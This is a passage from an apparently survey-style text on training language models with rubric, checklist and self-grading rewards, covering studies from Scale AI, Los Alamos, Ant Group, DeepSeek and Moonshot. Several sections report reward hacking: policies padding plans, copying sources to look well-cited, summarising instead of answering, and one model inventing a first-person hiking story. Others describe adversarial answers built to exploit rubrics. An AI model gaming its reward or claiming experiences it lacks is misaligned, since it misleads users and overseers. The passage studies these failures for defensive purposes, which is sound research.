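The judge can also weigh the criteria itself, by reading the whole rubric and the response and giving a single rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, call this implicit aggregation, and call the weighted sum of separate verdicts explicit aggregation. Implicit aggregation takes less compute, since it needs one rating per response instead of a verdict on each of seven or eight criteria. But a single rating could let the judge's general impression of a response influence its assessment of each criterion. According to *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, teachers adopted rubrics partly to prevent this in grading.

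Gunjal and colleagues compared the two on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Language models wrote the rubrics using reference answers. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. In the explicit version, essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, pitfall criteria, which reward avoiding common mistakes, 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional criteria 0.3, so meeting three optional criteria earned almost as much as meeting one essential criterion.

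In one of the three main baselines, the judge rated each response from 1 to 10 without any criteria. In another, it rated the response against the reference answer. The third used the same four generic criteria for every prompt, such as being concise and free of factual errors.

The holistic version did best overall. Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains over ratings without criteria of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Their first preprint had reported 28% on a smaller set of HealthBench conversations. Its advantage over rating against a reference answer was small but consistent. Generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. The researchers found fixed weights easier to interpret, but brittle and hard to tune.

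GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also graded the HealthBench responses, so part of the 31% gain may reflect that model's preferences in grading. The gain was much smaller on GPQA, which is a more independent test because its questions have fixed answers. Another model, GPT-4o, was used only when a program couldn't find the policy's choice.

A further experiment suggests that much of the benefit came from the reference answers. The researchers trained a policy on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. It scored 23.9% after training on ratings without criteria, 31.7% with ratings against a reference answer, and 35.9% with a rubric derived from a reference answer. The reference answer therefore added about eight points, and turning it into a rubric added about four more.

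The weights and penalties made little difference. A policy scored 37.2% with complete rubrics, the same without the pitfalls, and 38.8% without the importance labels. Cutting the rubric down to its essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls were poor because predicting what a model will get wrong takes human experience. Confusion over signs could also have contributed. Two published rubrics each contain a pitfall with a weight of −1, but one begins "Does not mention the risks", which describes a bad answer, and the other begins "The answer must not incorrectly assume", which describes a good one. The researchers say that they worded pitfalls positively for training, but if any like the first slipped through, the policy would have earned credit for making the mistake.

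Rubrics also helped smaller judges. Gunjal and colleagues took about 3,000 clinician-approved answers, had a language model write a worse version of each, and asked judges of various sizes to score both. Every judge scored the better answer higher more often when it had a rubric, and small judges improved the most. Policies trained with the smallest judge, which had 7 billion parameters, scored 22.0% without rubrics and 26.7% with them. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the scores were 24.9% and 25.0%, so the benefit doesn't depend simply on judge size.

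### Checklists for following instructions

Medical questions come with facts to check, but for everyday requests the instruction itself can supply the criteria. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes checklists for 130,000 instructions that people had sent to chatbots. To write each checklist, a language model looked at responses of varying quality, listed the ways they could fail, and gave each item a weight from 0 to 100.

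The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored each checklist item from 0 to 100 rather than answering yes or no, and the researchers averaged 25 samples of each score. Where a program could check an item, such as whether the text contains a certain word, they averaged the program's result with the judge's score. They then ranked two responses to each instruction by the weighted average of their item scores, and kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained on these pairs with DPO rather than GRPO. The checklist scores therefore determined which response was preferred, but the size of the difference had no direct effect on the update.

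One request was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 both to a good translation and to a jumble of several languages. With a checklist that included whether the text was an accurate and complete translation, it gave the good translation 95.2 and the jumble 0. The program gave both responses 100, so its scores alone would not have distinguished them.

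| Training signal | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Scalar reward model (Skywork) | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first three benchmarks test whether a model obeys precise constraints, and the last two test general helpfulness. Only training with the checklist improved on the starting model on every benchmark. But the scalar reward model did better than the checklist on both helpfulness tests, and much better on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title slightly overstates the result. The fairest comparison is with the same judge without a checklist, which made the policy worse on all five benchmarks.

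Programs grade IFEval, where the gain was tiny by the strict count in the table. A more lenient count, which allows for minor formatting differences, rose from 75.0 to 77.3. Language models do some or all of the grading on the other four benchmarks.

The checklist scores were less accurate than Skywork's on RewardBench, although training on them produced a policy that followed constraints better. The difference was widest on safety, where the checklists scored 71.4 and Skywork 93.0. The researchers say the method isn't a substitute for safety training. A list of what the user asked for is little help in judging whether the model should refuse the request.

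Grading with checklists takes a lot of compute. With 25 samples per item, it took 92 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. Using five samples cut this to 40 hours and worked about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but less reliably on the harder constraints in FollowBench. Early policies also learned to write an overview of a response instead of the response. To stop this, the researchers added an item to every checklist requiring the response to address the request directly and in a suitable tone.

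### Rubrics for writing

Defining a good story in advance is harder. Huang and colleagues, at the Chinese company Ant Group and Zhejiang University, tried to do so with more than 10,000 rubrics, some written by people, some by language models and some by both. Under a rubric for plain narrative, the judge looks for short sentences, concrete details and restrained emotion, and marks down anything that sounds mechanical or preachy. It scores each dimension from 1 to 5. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on only about 5,000 examples.

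The model's score rose from 77.8 to 81.9 on one creative writing test, from 75.7 to 80.1 on another, and from 73.4 to 79.6 on a test of emotional intelligence. Language models grade all three. The average gain over seven benchmarks was 5.2 points, which put the model ahead of the far larger DeepSeek-V3. The biggest gain, 13 points, was on Judgemark, which tests how well a model grades other models' writing. Without Judgemark, the average gain is 3.9 points. Huang and colleagues also collected human ratings, and report that standard benchmarks didn't consistently reflect them.

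One of their examples shows how a rubric can reward the wrong thing. When asked when in its life it had felt most alive, the original model replied that it had no such experiences and offered to help the user think about the question. The trained model told a story about a solo trek through the Swiss Alps as if it had been there. The published rubric for plain narrative doesn't cover honesty, and its call for authenticity applies only to the voice. The story also isn't very plain, since it describes a body as "a symphony of ache".

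Training on rubrics for one goal can worsen performance on another. Training only on creativity and empathy lowered the IFEval score by 5.9 points, while training only on following instructions lowered the emotional intelligence score by 2.2. Huang and colleagues call this the seesaw effect. They reduced it by training on strict instructions first and open-ended writing afterwards.

### Transfer to other reasoning tasks

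If a rubric teaches habits such as precision and attention to every part of a question, training on one kind of task might help with others. The writing study offers mixed evidence. After training, the model scored 4.2 and 0.8 points higher on two American maths competitions, but 2.7 points lower on GPQA-Diamond and 4.3 points lower on a coding test. Its average over five reasoning benchmarks fell from 73.8 to 73.4.

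Bhattarai and colleagues, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, tested whether training on scientific questions transfers to other tasks. A language model wrote roughly 100,000 questions, each with 5 to 10 weighted criteria, from a collection of about as many scientific and technical documents. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, saw only the question. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, also saw the passage that the question came from and could give partial credit on each criterion. Each update required 2,048 judgements, one for each of 32 responses to 64 questions.

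On questions held out of training, the policy's reward rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. Training it to imitate written answers had reached only 41.8%. But the same judge supplied the training rewards and graded this test, and Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that the policy learned to tailor its answers to that particular judge.

The other tests don't have this problem, because no judge graded them. They use exact answers or multiple choice.

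| Benchmark | Before training, % correct | After training, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 84.5 | 85.4 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 50.1 | 52.9 |
| GPQA Main (science) | 25.2 | 33.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 24.2 | 32.3 |

Training on scientific rubrics helped most on scientific questions, as expected. The gains are evidence of transfer, though weaker than they look. GPQA questions have four options, so the original model scored no better than chance, and some of the improvement may come from answering multiple-choice questions in a usable way rather than from better reasoning. The Diamond questions are also a subset of the main set, and the 8-point gain on them amounts to 16 questions. Bhattarai and colleagues trained the policy only once and report no margin of error. They also didn't run the imitation-trained model on these four tests, so their results don't show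 how much of the transfer came from the rubrics and how much from extra practice with scientific questions.

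## Who supplies the criteria and the judgement: people, stronger models or the model itself

Training on judgements involves three roles: writing the criteria, applying them and producing the answers. People did all three for Open Assistant, a public dataset of ranked answers. In RLHF, a model writes the answers and people judge them. Constitutional AI also used a language model as the judge, but people still wrote the principles. DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles. In one experiment from late 2025, a small open model wrote the criteria and applied them to answers from a further-trained copy of itself.

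### Criteria from people

Physicians wrote the criteria for OpenAI's HealthBench, which contains 5,000 conversations. The part that Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained on in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* averaged 11 criteria per conversation. Such specific criteria seem useful, since *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that criteria people write for a particular query identify the better of two responses more reliably than broader criteria do.

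HealthBench also tests how well judges' verdicts on individual criteria match those of physicians. GPT-4.1, the benchmark's standard judge, scores 0.709 out of 1, and the open model Qwen3-32B scores 0.670.

Physicians are expensive, so developers want to know how much better physicians' criteria are than a model's. For *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) had people write about 10 criteria for each of 1,500 everyday prompts and experts write about 18 for each of 1,864 science and maths prompts. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote a second set of criteria for the same prompts. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each set. The GPQA scores in the table come from training on the expert prompts, and the other scores come from training on the everyday ones.

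| Source of reward | Held-out rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Ratings without criteria | 58.8 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 34.5 |
| Criteria from o3-mini | 58.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 36.6 |
| Criteria from people | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 36.2 |
| Criteria from people, with additions during training | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 38.1 |

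The human criteria beat o3-mini's on seven of the study's nine measures, but that count overstates their advantage. The held-out rubrics came from the same annotation project as the training rubrics, so they favour a policy trained on human criteria. The lead on AlpacaEval disappears after correcting for length, which suggests that training on the human criteria mostly made the policy write longer responses. The difference on GPQA is less than one question.

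### Criteria from models

A model that sees only the prompt tends to write generic criteria, which nearly every decent answer meets. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), working mainly at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, tried to prevent this in *RubricHub*, a dataset of about 110,000 prompts and rubrics. First, a model reads a reference response along with the prompt, so that its criteria concern things an actual answer might contain. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, do this independently, and another model call merges their lists. Finally, a model compares two excellent responses and adds criteria for what makes them excellent. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become a check that the code handles a certain edge case in linear time. Medical and writing prompts have more than 30 criteria on average, and even a strong open model, Qwen3-235B, earns only about 60% of the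 credit.

In their most informative experiment, the researchers took the medical prompts from *Rubrics as Rewards* and changed only the rubrics, which raised the policy's HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. Their best 14-billion-parameter policy for medical prompts scored 69.3 on HealthBench, which is itself graded with rubrics, compared with 67.2 for GPT-5. A separate policy, trained on science prompts, remained far behind GPT-5 on GPQA-Diamond, which has fixed answers, scoring 58.5 against GPT-5's 85.7.

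None of this guarantees that people would agree with the criteria. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used people's choices between research reports to train a model that writes rubrics. Choosing between two reports takes an expert less effort than writing a rubric, and the trained model can write rubrics for new questions. The researchers collected over 5,000 questions with two reports each. Sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree, made the choices, and at least three of them compared each pair. The researchers kept pairs of good reports because the model learns little about subtle differences from an obvious choice.

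They then trained the rubric writer with GRPO, using the reward

$$R = aP + bQ + F$$

$P$ is +1 if a judge using the rubric scores the experts' preferred report higher, and −1 otherwise. $Q$ is a language model's rating of the rubric's coherence, coverage and relevance. $F$ is −1 if a program can't read the rubric and 0 if it can. The constants $a$ and $b$ are weights. Human judgement enters only through $P$, so a rubric can give the right report a higher score for the wrong reasons, as can a judge trained only on verdicts. Research agents trained on the resulting rubrics improved on a public benchmark, although language models also grade that benchmark.

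Rubricon, a method from October 2026, uses no human labels. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, collect answers to each prompt from a stronger and a weaker model and calculate, for each criterion $c$,

$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of the stronger model} - \text{pass rate of the weaker model}$$

If the weaker model meets a criterion noticeably more often, the criterion probably rewards the wrong thing, and Rubricon deletes it. Rubricon also keeps whichever of five draft rubrics has the highest average $e(c)$, then has a model look for gaps. The resulting rubrics ranked responses more like expert rubrics did, with 9% better alignment than the best rival method. The rivals included the rubric writer from Lv and colleagues. The researchers also compared rubric scores with people's choices in RubricBench, a dataset of human preferences. Tkachenko and colleagues use pass rates because,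 they write, existing models can't properly judge their own rubrics. But when the stronger model makes a mistake that the weaker one avoids, a criterion that catches the mistake gets a negative $e(c)$ and may be deleted.

### Revising the criteria during training

Even a good rubric can't cover everything a policy will produce. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about testing for carbon dioxide, with a criterion that rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. The rubric gives full credit both to an answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility and to one that adds the useful point that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, because its writer anticipated neither addition.

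Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, therefore revise the rubrics while the policy trains. DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter research agent, which searches the web and scientific papers and then writes a long answer with citations. The revision works like this:

1. Before training, a program searches for the question online. GPT-4.1 reads the results and writes the first criteria, which stay in use throughout.
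2. In a training step, the policy writes several answers to the question, running its own searches for each.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the answers, the searches and the existing criteria, and proposes new criteria. Positive ones reward strengths or facts that the old list missed. Negative ones penalise bad habits, such as copying retrieved passages word for word to make the citations look precise.
4. GPT-4.1-mini gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. The weighted total becomes the reward, and GRPO updates the policy.
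5. A program deletes any added criterion on which all the answers scored the same. It ranks the others by how much the scores varied, and keeps a fixed number from the top of the list.

The last step avoids checking criteria that no longer affect the update. But it also removes the criterion against copying once the policy stops copying passages, so if the copying resumes, GPT-4.1 has to detect it again.

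Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average over four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, about level with OpenAI's 2025 research agent at 64.9. Revising the rubrics accounted for only a small part of this gain, up to two points, though its contribution was still growing as training went on. Basing the initial rubrics on search results also helped. In a shorter experiment with fixed criteria, a policy that started at 54.7 reached 56.7 when the model writing the criteria had search results, 55.6 when that model relied on memory, and 54.8 when every question had the same general rubric.

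Rezaei and colleagues add criteria to human-written rubrics. At each step, o3-mini compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version and turns the differences into about eight new criteria. The new criteria helped on every measure (last row of their table), including AlpacaEval after the length correction, where the human criteria alone had not helped. When o3-mini saw one answer at a time instead of a pair, the policy did almost as well on the held-out rubrics (62.9) but much worse on AlpacaEval (48.1).

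They also offer a mathematical reason to fill gaps in a rubric. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, and the rubric contains only some of them. Then the error in the direction of the policy's update has an upper limit:

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

Here $g_U$ is the update direction under the true reward, $g_R$ is the direction under the rubric, and $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria. The square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. Adding a missing criterion lowers the limit, but the proof assumes that every criterion in the rubric is a true one with the right weight. If o3-mini adds a criterion that doesn't matter, or that rewards a mistake, the update gets worse and the formula no longer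 applies.

### Tests of machine-written criteria

Some machine-written criteria reward mistakes. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for such criteria using questions that can't be answered honestly in the form requested. In one case, the user wants a single exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, based only on a supplied set of documents. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very weak evidence on hospital patients, so an honest reply has to say that they don't support any figure. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit on one criterion for the answer 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials existed. A reply giving that figure scored 100 out of 100, and an honest reply scored 36.

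The benchmark has 169 such tasks, along with 48 answerable ones that can expose rubrics which reward refusal too freely. The impossible tasks include questions with false premises, conflicting sources and requests for complete lists that nobody could compile. Each comes with a certificate that sets out what an honest answer must acknowledge and what it may not claim. The model writing the rubric sees the question and the documents, but not the certificate. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score well, and Claude Haiku 4.5 grades it. The rubric fails if

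$$J(a^*) \ge J(a_0) \quad \text{and } a^* \text{ violates the certificate}$$

where $J$ is the rubric score, $a^*$ the attacker's answer and $a_0$ an honest answer prepared in advance.

On 150 of the tasks, rubrics written by the eleven models failed between 8% and 26% of the time, with Claude Opus 5 doing best and GPT-5.4-mini worst. On 45 tasks that the researchers picked because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the rates ran from 36% to 98%. Telling the models to guard against unsupported claims didn't eliminate these failures. Rubrics based on the certificates never failed on the 45 tasks, which shows that sound rubrics for them are possible. However, this result is partly built in, because the same certificates define what counts as a violation.

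The exact rates are uncertain. Claude Opus 5 also decided whether answers violated the certificates, and when Qin and colleagues changed only the setup for that decision, the failure rate for one set of 45 rubrics rose from 33% to 76% or 67%. The attack is also harsher than ordinary training in one respect, because the attacker can read the rubric while a policy usually receives only the resulting reward, although a policy gets thousands of attempts.

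Developers can use the same kind of attack to repair a rubric before training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write a bad answer that still meets every criterion. For the question "What is the capital of France?", a rubric might check only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also puts Paris in Asia would get full marks. A second model call confirms that the flaw is serious, a third revises the rubric, and a fourth checks that the revision catches the flaw without damaging the other criteria. The process repeats until three rounds in a row bring no change, up to a maximum of seven rounds.

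The researchers measured how often each kind of rubric gave the better of two responses the higher score, averaged over nine test sets. Rubrics that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote in one go scored 70.1%, the best existing method scored 74.0%, and RubricArmor scored 77.1%. When the model's sample answers weren't designed to exploit the rubric, the score was 72.8%, so the attacks account for much of the gain. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. But the attacker, the quality judge and the two repair agents were all the same Gemini model, so all four would miss an error that Gemini doesn't detect.

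### When the policy grades itself

The same worry applies more strongly when a policy is its own judge. Lee and colleagues scored helpful dialogue with a fixed, exact copy of the starting policy. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) instead let the judge change along with the policy. They reasoned that a judge that learns only from people can't become much better than they are, and that a fixed judge can't improve as the policy does.

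The researchers started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 examples of grading. A model produced the grades, but the researchers kept only those whose order matched human rankings. The fine-tuned model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each one three times on a five-point scale. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-graded answers for DPO, then repeated the process with the improved model.

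After the initial fine-tuning, the model beat GPT-4 Turbo in 9.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by GPT-4. One round of training on its own grades raised this to 15.4%, and a second raised it to 20.4%. The model's grades also came to agree more closely with human rankings it hadn't trained on. The researchers stopped after two rounds and expected the effect to level off eventually. The model didn't improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also notes the poor results in mathematics, and has the model grade individual steps of a solution instead.

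The case for self-grading depends on the idea that judging an answer is easier than producing one. For example, a reader can notice that a research plan has no control group without being able to design the study. If the same is true of a model, its verdicts can contain information that its first attempts don't, and training on those verdicts can teach it to use that information in its answers.

The objection is that a model can't correct an error it shares with its judge. Suppose a model hasn't learned that blood thinners make a head injury more dangerous. A copy of it used as the judge will give a high score to an answer that tells the father to wait and see. If the policy advises an examination instead, the copy may mark that answer down as alarmist, and training will then make the right advice rarer. A stronger judge might avoid this, and so might a physician's criterion that the answer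 must advise an examination today. The copy then only has to check whether the answer includes that advice. It will still miss any danger that the physician's criteria leave out.

Ye and colleagues, at Ant Group, tested self-grading with criteria from physicians. Their policy, Qwen3-32B, trained on the 4,000 easier HealthBench conversations and took its test on the 1,000 hardest, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. (Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also judges its own answers, but by comparing pairs against a short list of criteria.)

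| Judge during training | HealthBench Hard score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.147 |
| Fixed copy of the starting model | 0.446 |
| The policy itself | 0.486 |
| The policy itself, with more varied grading | 0.500 |

Most of the gain came with the fixed copy as judge, and letting the judge change with the policy added about four points. The policy's agreement with physicians didn't fall during training, although training didn't reward good grading. Self-grading also cut the time per step by up to 30%, because the researchers no longer had to run a separate judge. The physicians' criteria seem to have mattered a great deal, since 4,000 synthetic examples brought smaller gains.

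Qwen3-32B is a lenient judge. Before training, it gave its own answers 0.288 on the hard conversations, almost twice the 0.147 that GPT-4.1 gave them. Ye and colleagues attribute this leniency to grading errors. Such errors are unlikely to be uniform, so they could do harm under GRPO, where uniform leniency would not. Adding 1,000 of GPT-4.1's verdicts to the training helped a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, but not Qwen3-32B. The trained policy's answers also became long-winded and less clear and readable.

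### Where the gains stop

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) tracked how self-grading goes wrong. They wanted a model to write better research plans, which are slow and expensive to test by doing the research. They drew outside knowledge from published papers. For the machine-learning version, Llama 4 Maverick processed 6,872 papers and extracted from each a research goal, criteria that a good plan should meet and a summary of what the researchers had done. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the best ten criteria. The policy, Qwen3-30B, was given only the goal, while a frozen copy of it graded the plans using the criteria and the summary.

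The copy graded too leniently at first, so the researchers told it to list a plan's weaknesses before grading. For each criterion, it then checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific, having no overlooked flaws and not wasting money. A criterion counted as met only if the copy found no violation. Plans longer than 750 words lost a point, because otherwise the policy could raise its score just by including more material.

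Twenty-five experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and when all the experts agreed, they chose it for 31 goals and the other plan for 2. They rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. This is better evidence than most studies of self-grading have, because the experts took no part in the training. But they found the trained model's plans somewhat less clear about what to do and less feasible, preferring them on feasibility only 36% of the time.

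The scores from the copy, which supplied the reward, kept rising throughout training. Claude Sonnet 4, which graded the same plans without supplying any reward, agreed with the copy at first, but its scores stopped rising with the copy's from about step 120. The plans had begun to include superfluous detail, which the copy apparently scored as specificity. On cost and effort, the copy's scores rose while Claude's fell. The researchers therefore used the version from step 100.

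They also varied the judge and the information it received, using a 4-billion-parameter policy that Claude scored on held-out goals. With a copy of itself as the judge, the policy's score rose from 12.0 to 21.7, or to 20.0 without the summaries of the original research. With the much larger Qwen3-30B as the judge, it reached 23.3, though with twice as many training steps. Removing a penalty for straying from the starting model raised that to 29.7, and then removing the criteria for each goal lowered it to 20.9. In this experiment, good criteria improved the score more than a larger judge did.

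DR Tulu gives similar results. Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model that DR Tulu started from. After 1,000 steps the policy had gained 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. The policy could therefore improve during reinforcement learning without a stronger model's judgement, although it had earlier imitated 16,000 examples from GPT-5. Qwen3-8B could also compare several answers, each informed by different searches, which gave it more information than a single answer would.

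These experiments suggest that self-grading works best when the judge has information the policy lacked while writing, such as a physician's criteria, a published paper or a set of rival answers. Once that information runs out and the judge relies only on the model's own preferences, the answers stop improving or become padded. Goel and colleagues used a stronger model to find that point, and note that a developer training the strongest model available would need human experts instead.

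### What people still provide

People can play an even smaller part. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-32B to expand 6,000 writing prompts into 19,000, write a rubric for each, produce the sample answers and score the policy's attempts. A small model learned to write rubrics for new requests, and the policy reads the rubric before writing. People reviewed the prompts, and four experts helped evaluate the finished models. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 0.863 on a writing benchmark, up from 0.681 and above Qwen3-32B's 0.788. The judge seems to have trained a better writer than itself, though part of the lead may come from the rubric the policy also had during the test.

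Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, arrange such methods in levels. At the lowest level, people judge individual answers. At the second, their judgements go into a reusable evaluator. At the third, rewards no longer need human evaluation, and at the fourth, models create the tasks as well. At the top level, which is still an ideal, the policy, its rewards and its tasks all develop together. They warn that as rewards depend less on independent evidence, errors are more likely to be shared and policies can exploit the reward more easily. The table sorts the arrangements by what people still contribute.

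| What people provide | Example | Source of the criteria | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria for every prompt | Ye and colleagues | Physicians | The policy itself |
| Criteria, which a model extends | Rezaei and colleagues | Annotators and o3-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
| Reference answers | Su and colleagues | The reference answer | Qwen2.5-72B or a smaller model trained on its verdicts |
| Published research | Goel and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick, from the papers | A frozen copy of the policy |
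| Choices between two reports | Lv and colleagues | A model trained on those choices | Qwen3-235B |
| Sample answers and rankings | Yuan and colleagues | One five-point scale for all prompts | The policy itself |
| Mainly prompts | Shao and colleagues, for DR Tulu | GPT-4.1 or the starting model | GPT-4.1-mini or the starting model |
| Starting prompts, prompt review and final checks | Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B |

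## What developers say about judges in their released models

Most of the policies in these experiments were small, and researchers trained them to test a method. Companies may train the models they release quite differently, and the best evidence of how is the technical report a developer publishes with a model. A research paper from the same company is weaker evidence. For example, the DeepSeek-GRM paper by Liu and colleagues doesn't report using the judge to train any model DeepSeek released.

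### DeepSeek-V3: the model votes on its own answers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) describes using rules wherever possible, such as checking a maths answer in a set format or running code against test cases, because rules are hard to manipulate. A reward model was used for the remaining questions. If a question had a free-form reference answer, the reward model judged whether the response matched it. For questions with no definite answer, as in creative writing, it assessed the response using only the question and the response itself.

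DeepSeek's researchers trained this reward model from versions of DeepSeek-V3 that had finished imitation training. Their preference data included both the reward and the reasoning that led to it, which they say reduced the risk of reward hacking on some tasks. That puts the model between a scalar reward model and a generative one. Their report doesn't specify whether the reward model wrote out its reasoning when it scored the policy's outputs.

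DeepSeek-V3 also judged open-ended answers directly. On RewardBench, it averaged 87.0 with a single judgement, against 86.7 for the best version of GPT-4o and 88.7 for the best version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A majority vote over six judgements raised its average to 89.6. Voting helped most on reasoning, raising the score from 84.3 to 89.2, while the score on easy chat comparisons stayed at 96.9. The researchers then used DeepSeek-V3's votes as feedback on open-ended questions during its own training.

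DeepSeek used its model's votes as feedback wherever a hard-coded check was impractical. It calls this "the constitutional AI approach" and cites Bai and colleagues, who had used AI labels only for harmlessness. DeepSeek reports a significant improvement in "subjective evaluations" and says that extra written principles can steer the model in a chosen direction. It also describes a language model as a general means of turning unstructured information into rewards. Two years after Constitutional AI, DeepSeek was therefore using the name for a method of improving answers in general.

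It is hard to tell how much the votes improved DeepSeek-V3, because the report doesn't isolate their effect. The model scored 70.0 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 50.5 for DeepSeek-V2.5, but it was also almost three times as large and had learned from the reasoning of an internal R1 model. The report also doesn't specify whether the votes went directly into GRPO or into the data for the reward model. They were used only in post-training, which took about 5,000 of the 2.8 million GPU hours.

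DeepSeek-R1, which followed a few weeks later, kept learned rewards away from reasoning and used them for helpfulness and safety.

### Kimi K2: a critic that trains alongside the policy

Moonshot released Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters, in July 2025. Its report, *Kimi K2* (2025), is much more specific about judges, which the company used at several stages.

Judges first helped choose examples for Moonshot's model to imitate. To teach it to use unfamiliar software tools, the company collected more than 3,000 real tools and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones, then had a model write tasks for them, each with a rubric. Agents attempted the tasks in a simulator, and a judge kept only the attempts that met the rubric. For coding, where a simulator might be too unrealistic, the company also ran real programs and tests.

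During Kimi K2's reinforcement learning, Moonshot used programs to reward whatever they could check. A judge handled instructions that need some interpretation, and an additional check looked for responses that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction. Moonshot also trained a faithfulness judge, which goes through a response sentence by sentence to detect factual claims that the supplied context doesn't support, and used its verdicts as a reward. Kimi K2 later scored 88.5, ahead of every open rival, on FACTS Grounding, which tests whether answers stick to the documents provided. However, the faithfulness judge was inspired by FACTS Grounding's evaluation method, so the test resembled the training reward.

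For creative writing and open-ended questions, Moonshot used what it calls a self-critique rubric reward. Suppose a user asks for a eulogy. The policy writes several, and a critic, also Kimi K2, compares them in pairs and ranks them all. The critic had learned the basics of judging beforehand, by imitation training on public and in-house preference data. It works from three kinds of rubric:

- Core rubrics apply to every response. There are three. One calls for clear answers without needless detail, one for natural and engaged conversation, and one for an objective tone without flattery or remarks about the conversation itself.
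- Prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking. One forbids opening with praise for the user or the question, and the other forbids explaining why the response is a good one.
- Human-written rubrics come from Moonshot's data team and cover particular kinds of instruction.

Moonshot can make some of these rubrics mandatory. The critic may weigh the others against its own preferences, so the published rubrics don't fully determine which eulogy it chooses.

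The ranking has to become a number before the policy can learn from it, and the report's description of the critic doesn't give the conversion. It does give the rule that uses the number. For $K$ responses to a prompt $x$, training minimises the average of

$$\left(r(x, y_i) - \bar{r}(x) - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^2$$

where $r(x, y_i)$ is the reward of response $y_i$, $\bar{r}(x)$ is the average reward of the group, and the fraction compares the probability of the response under the new policy and the old one. The square is zero when the logarithm equals $(r - \bar{r})/\tau$. A response with an above-average reward should therefore become more likely, and a larger $\tau$ keeps the change smaller. As in GRPO, the other responses serve as the baseline. But the rule doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a group whose rewards are 40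 times as spread out pushes the policy 40 times as hard. Tiny differences due to noise do less damage than in GRPO, but it matters more how the critic's ranking becomes a number.

### Updating the critic on tasks with known answers

A fixed critic might become less reliable as the policy changes, and a critic trained only on its own judgements might drift. To address both problems, Moonshot keeps training the critic on the policy's latest attempts at problems that a program can check. If the policy writes eight solutions to a maths problem and three are right, the critic can learn to prefer those three. The company hopes this training carries over to tasks that a program can't check, and describes the critic's subjective judgements as grounded in verifiable data.

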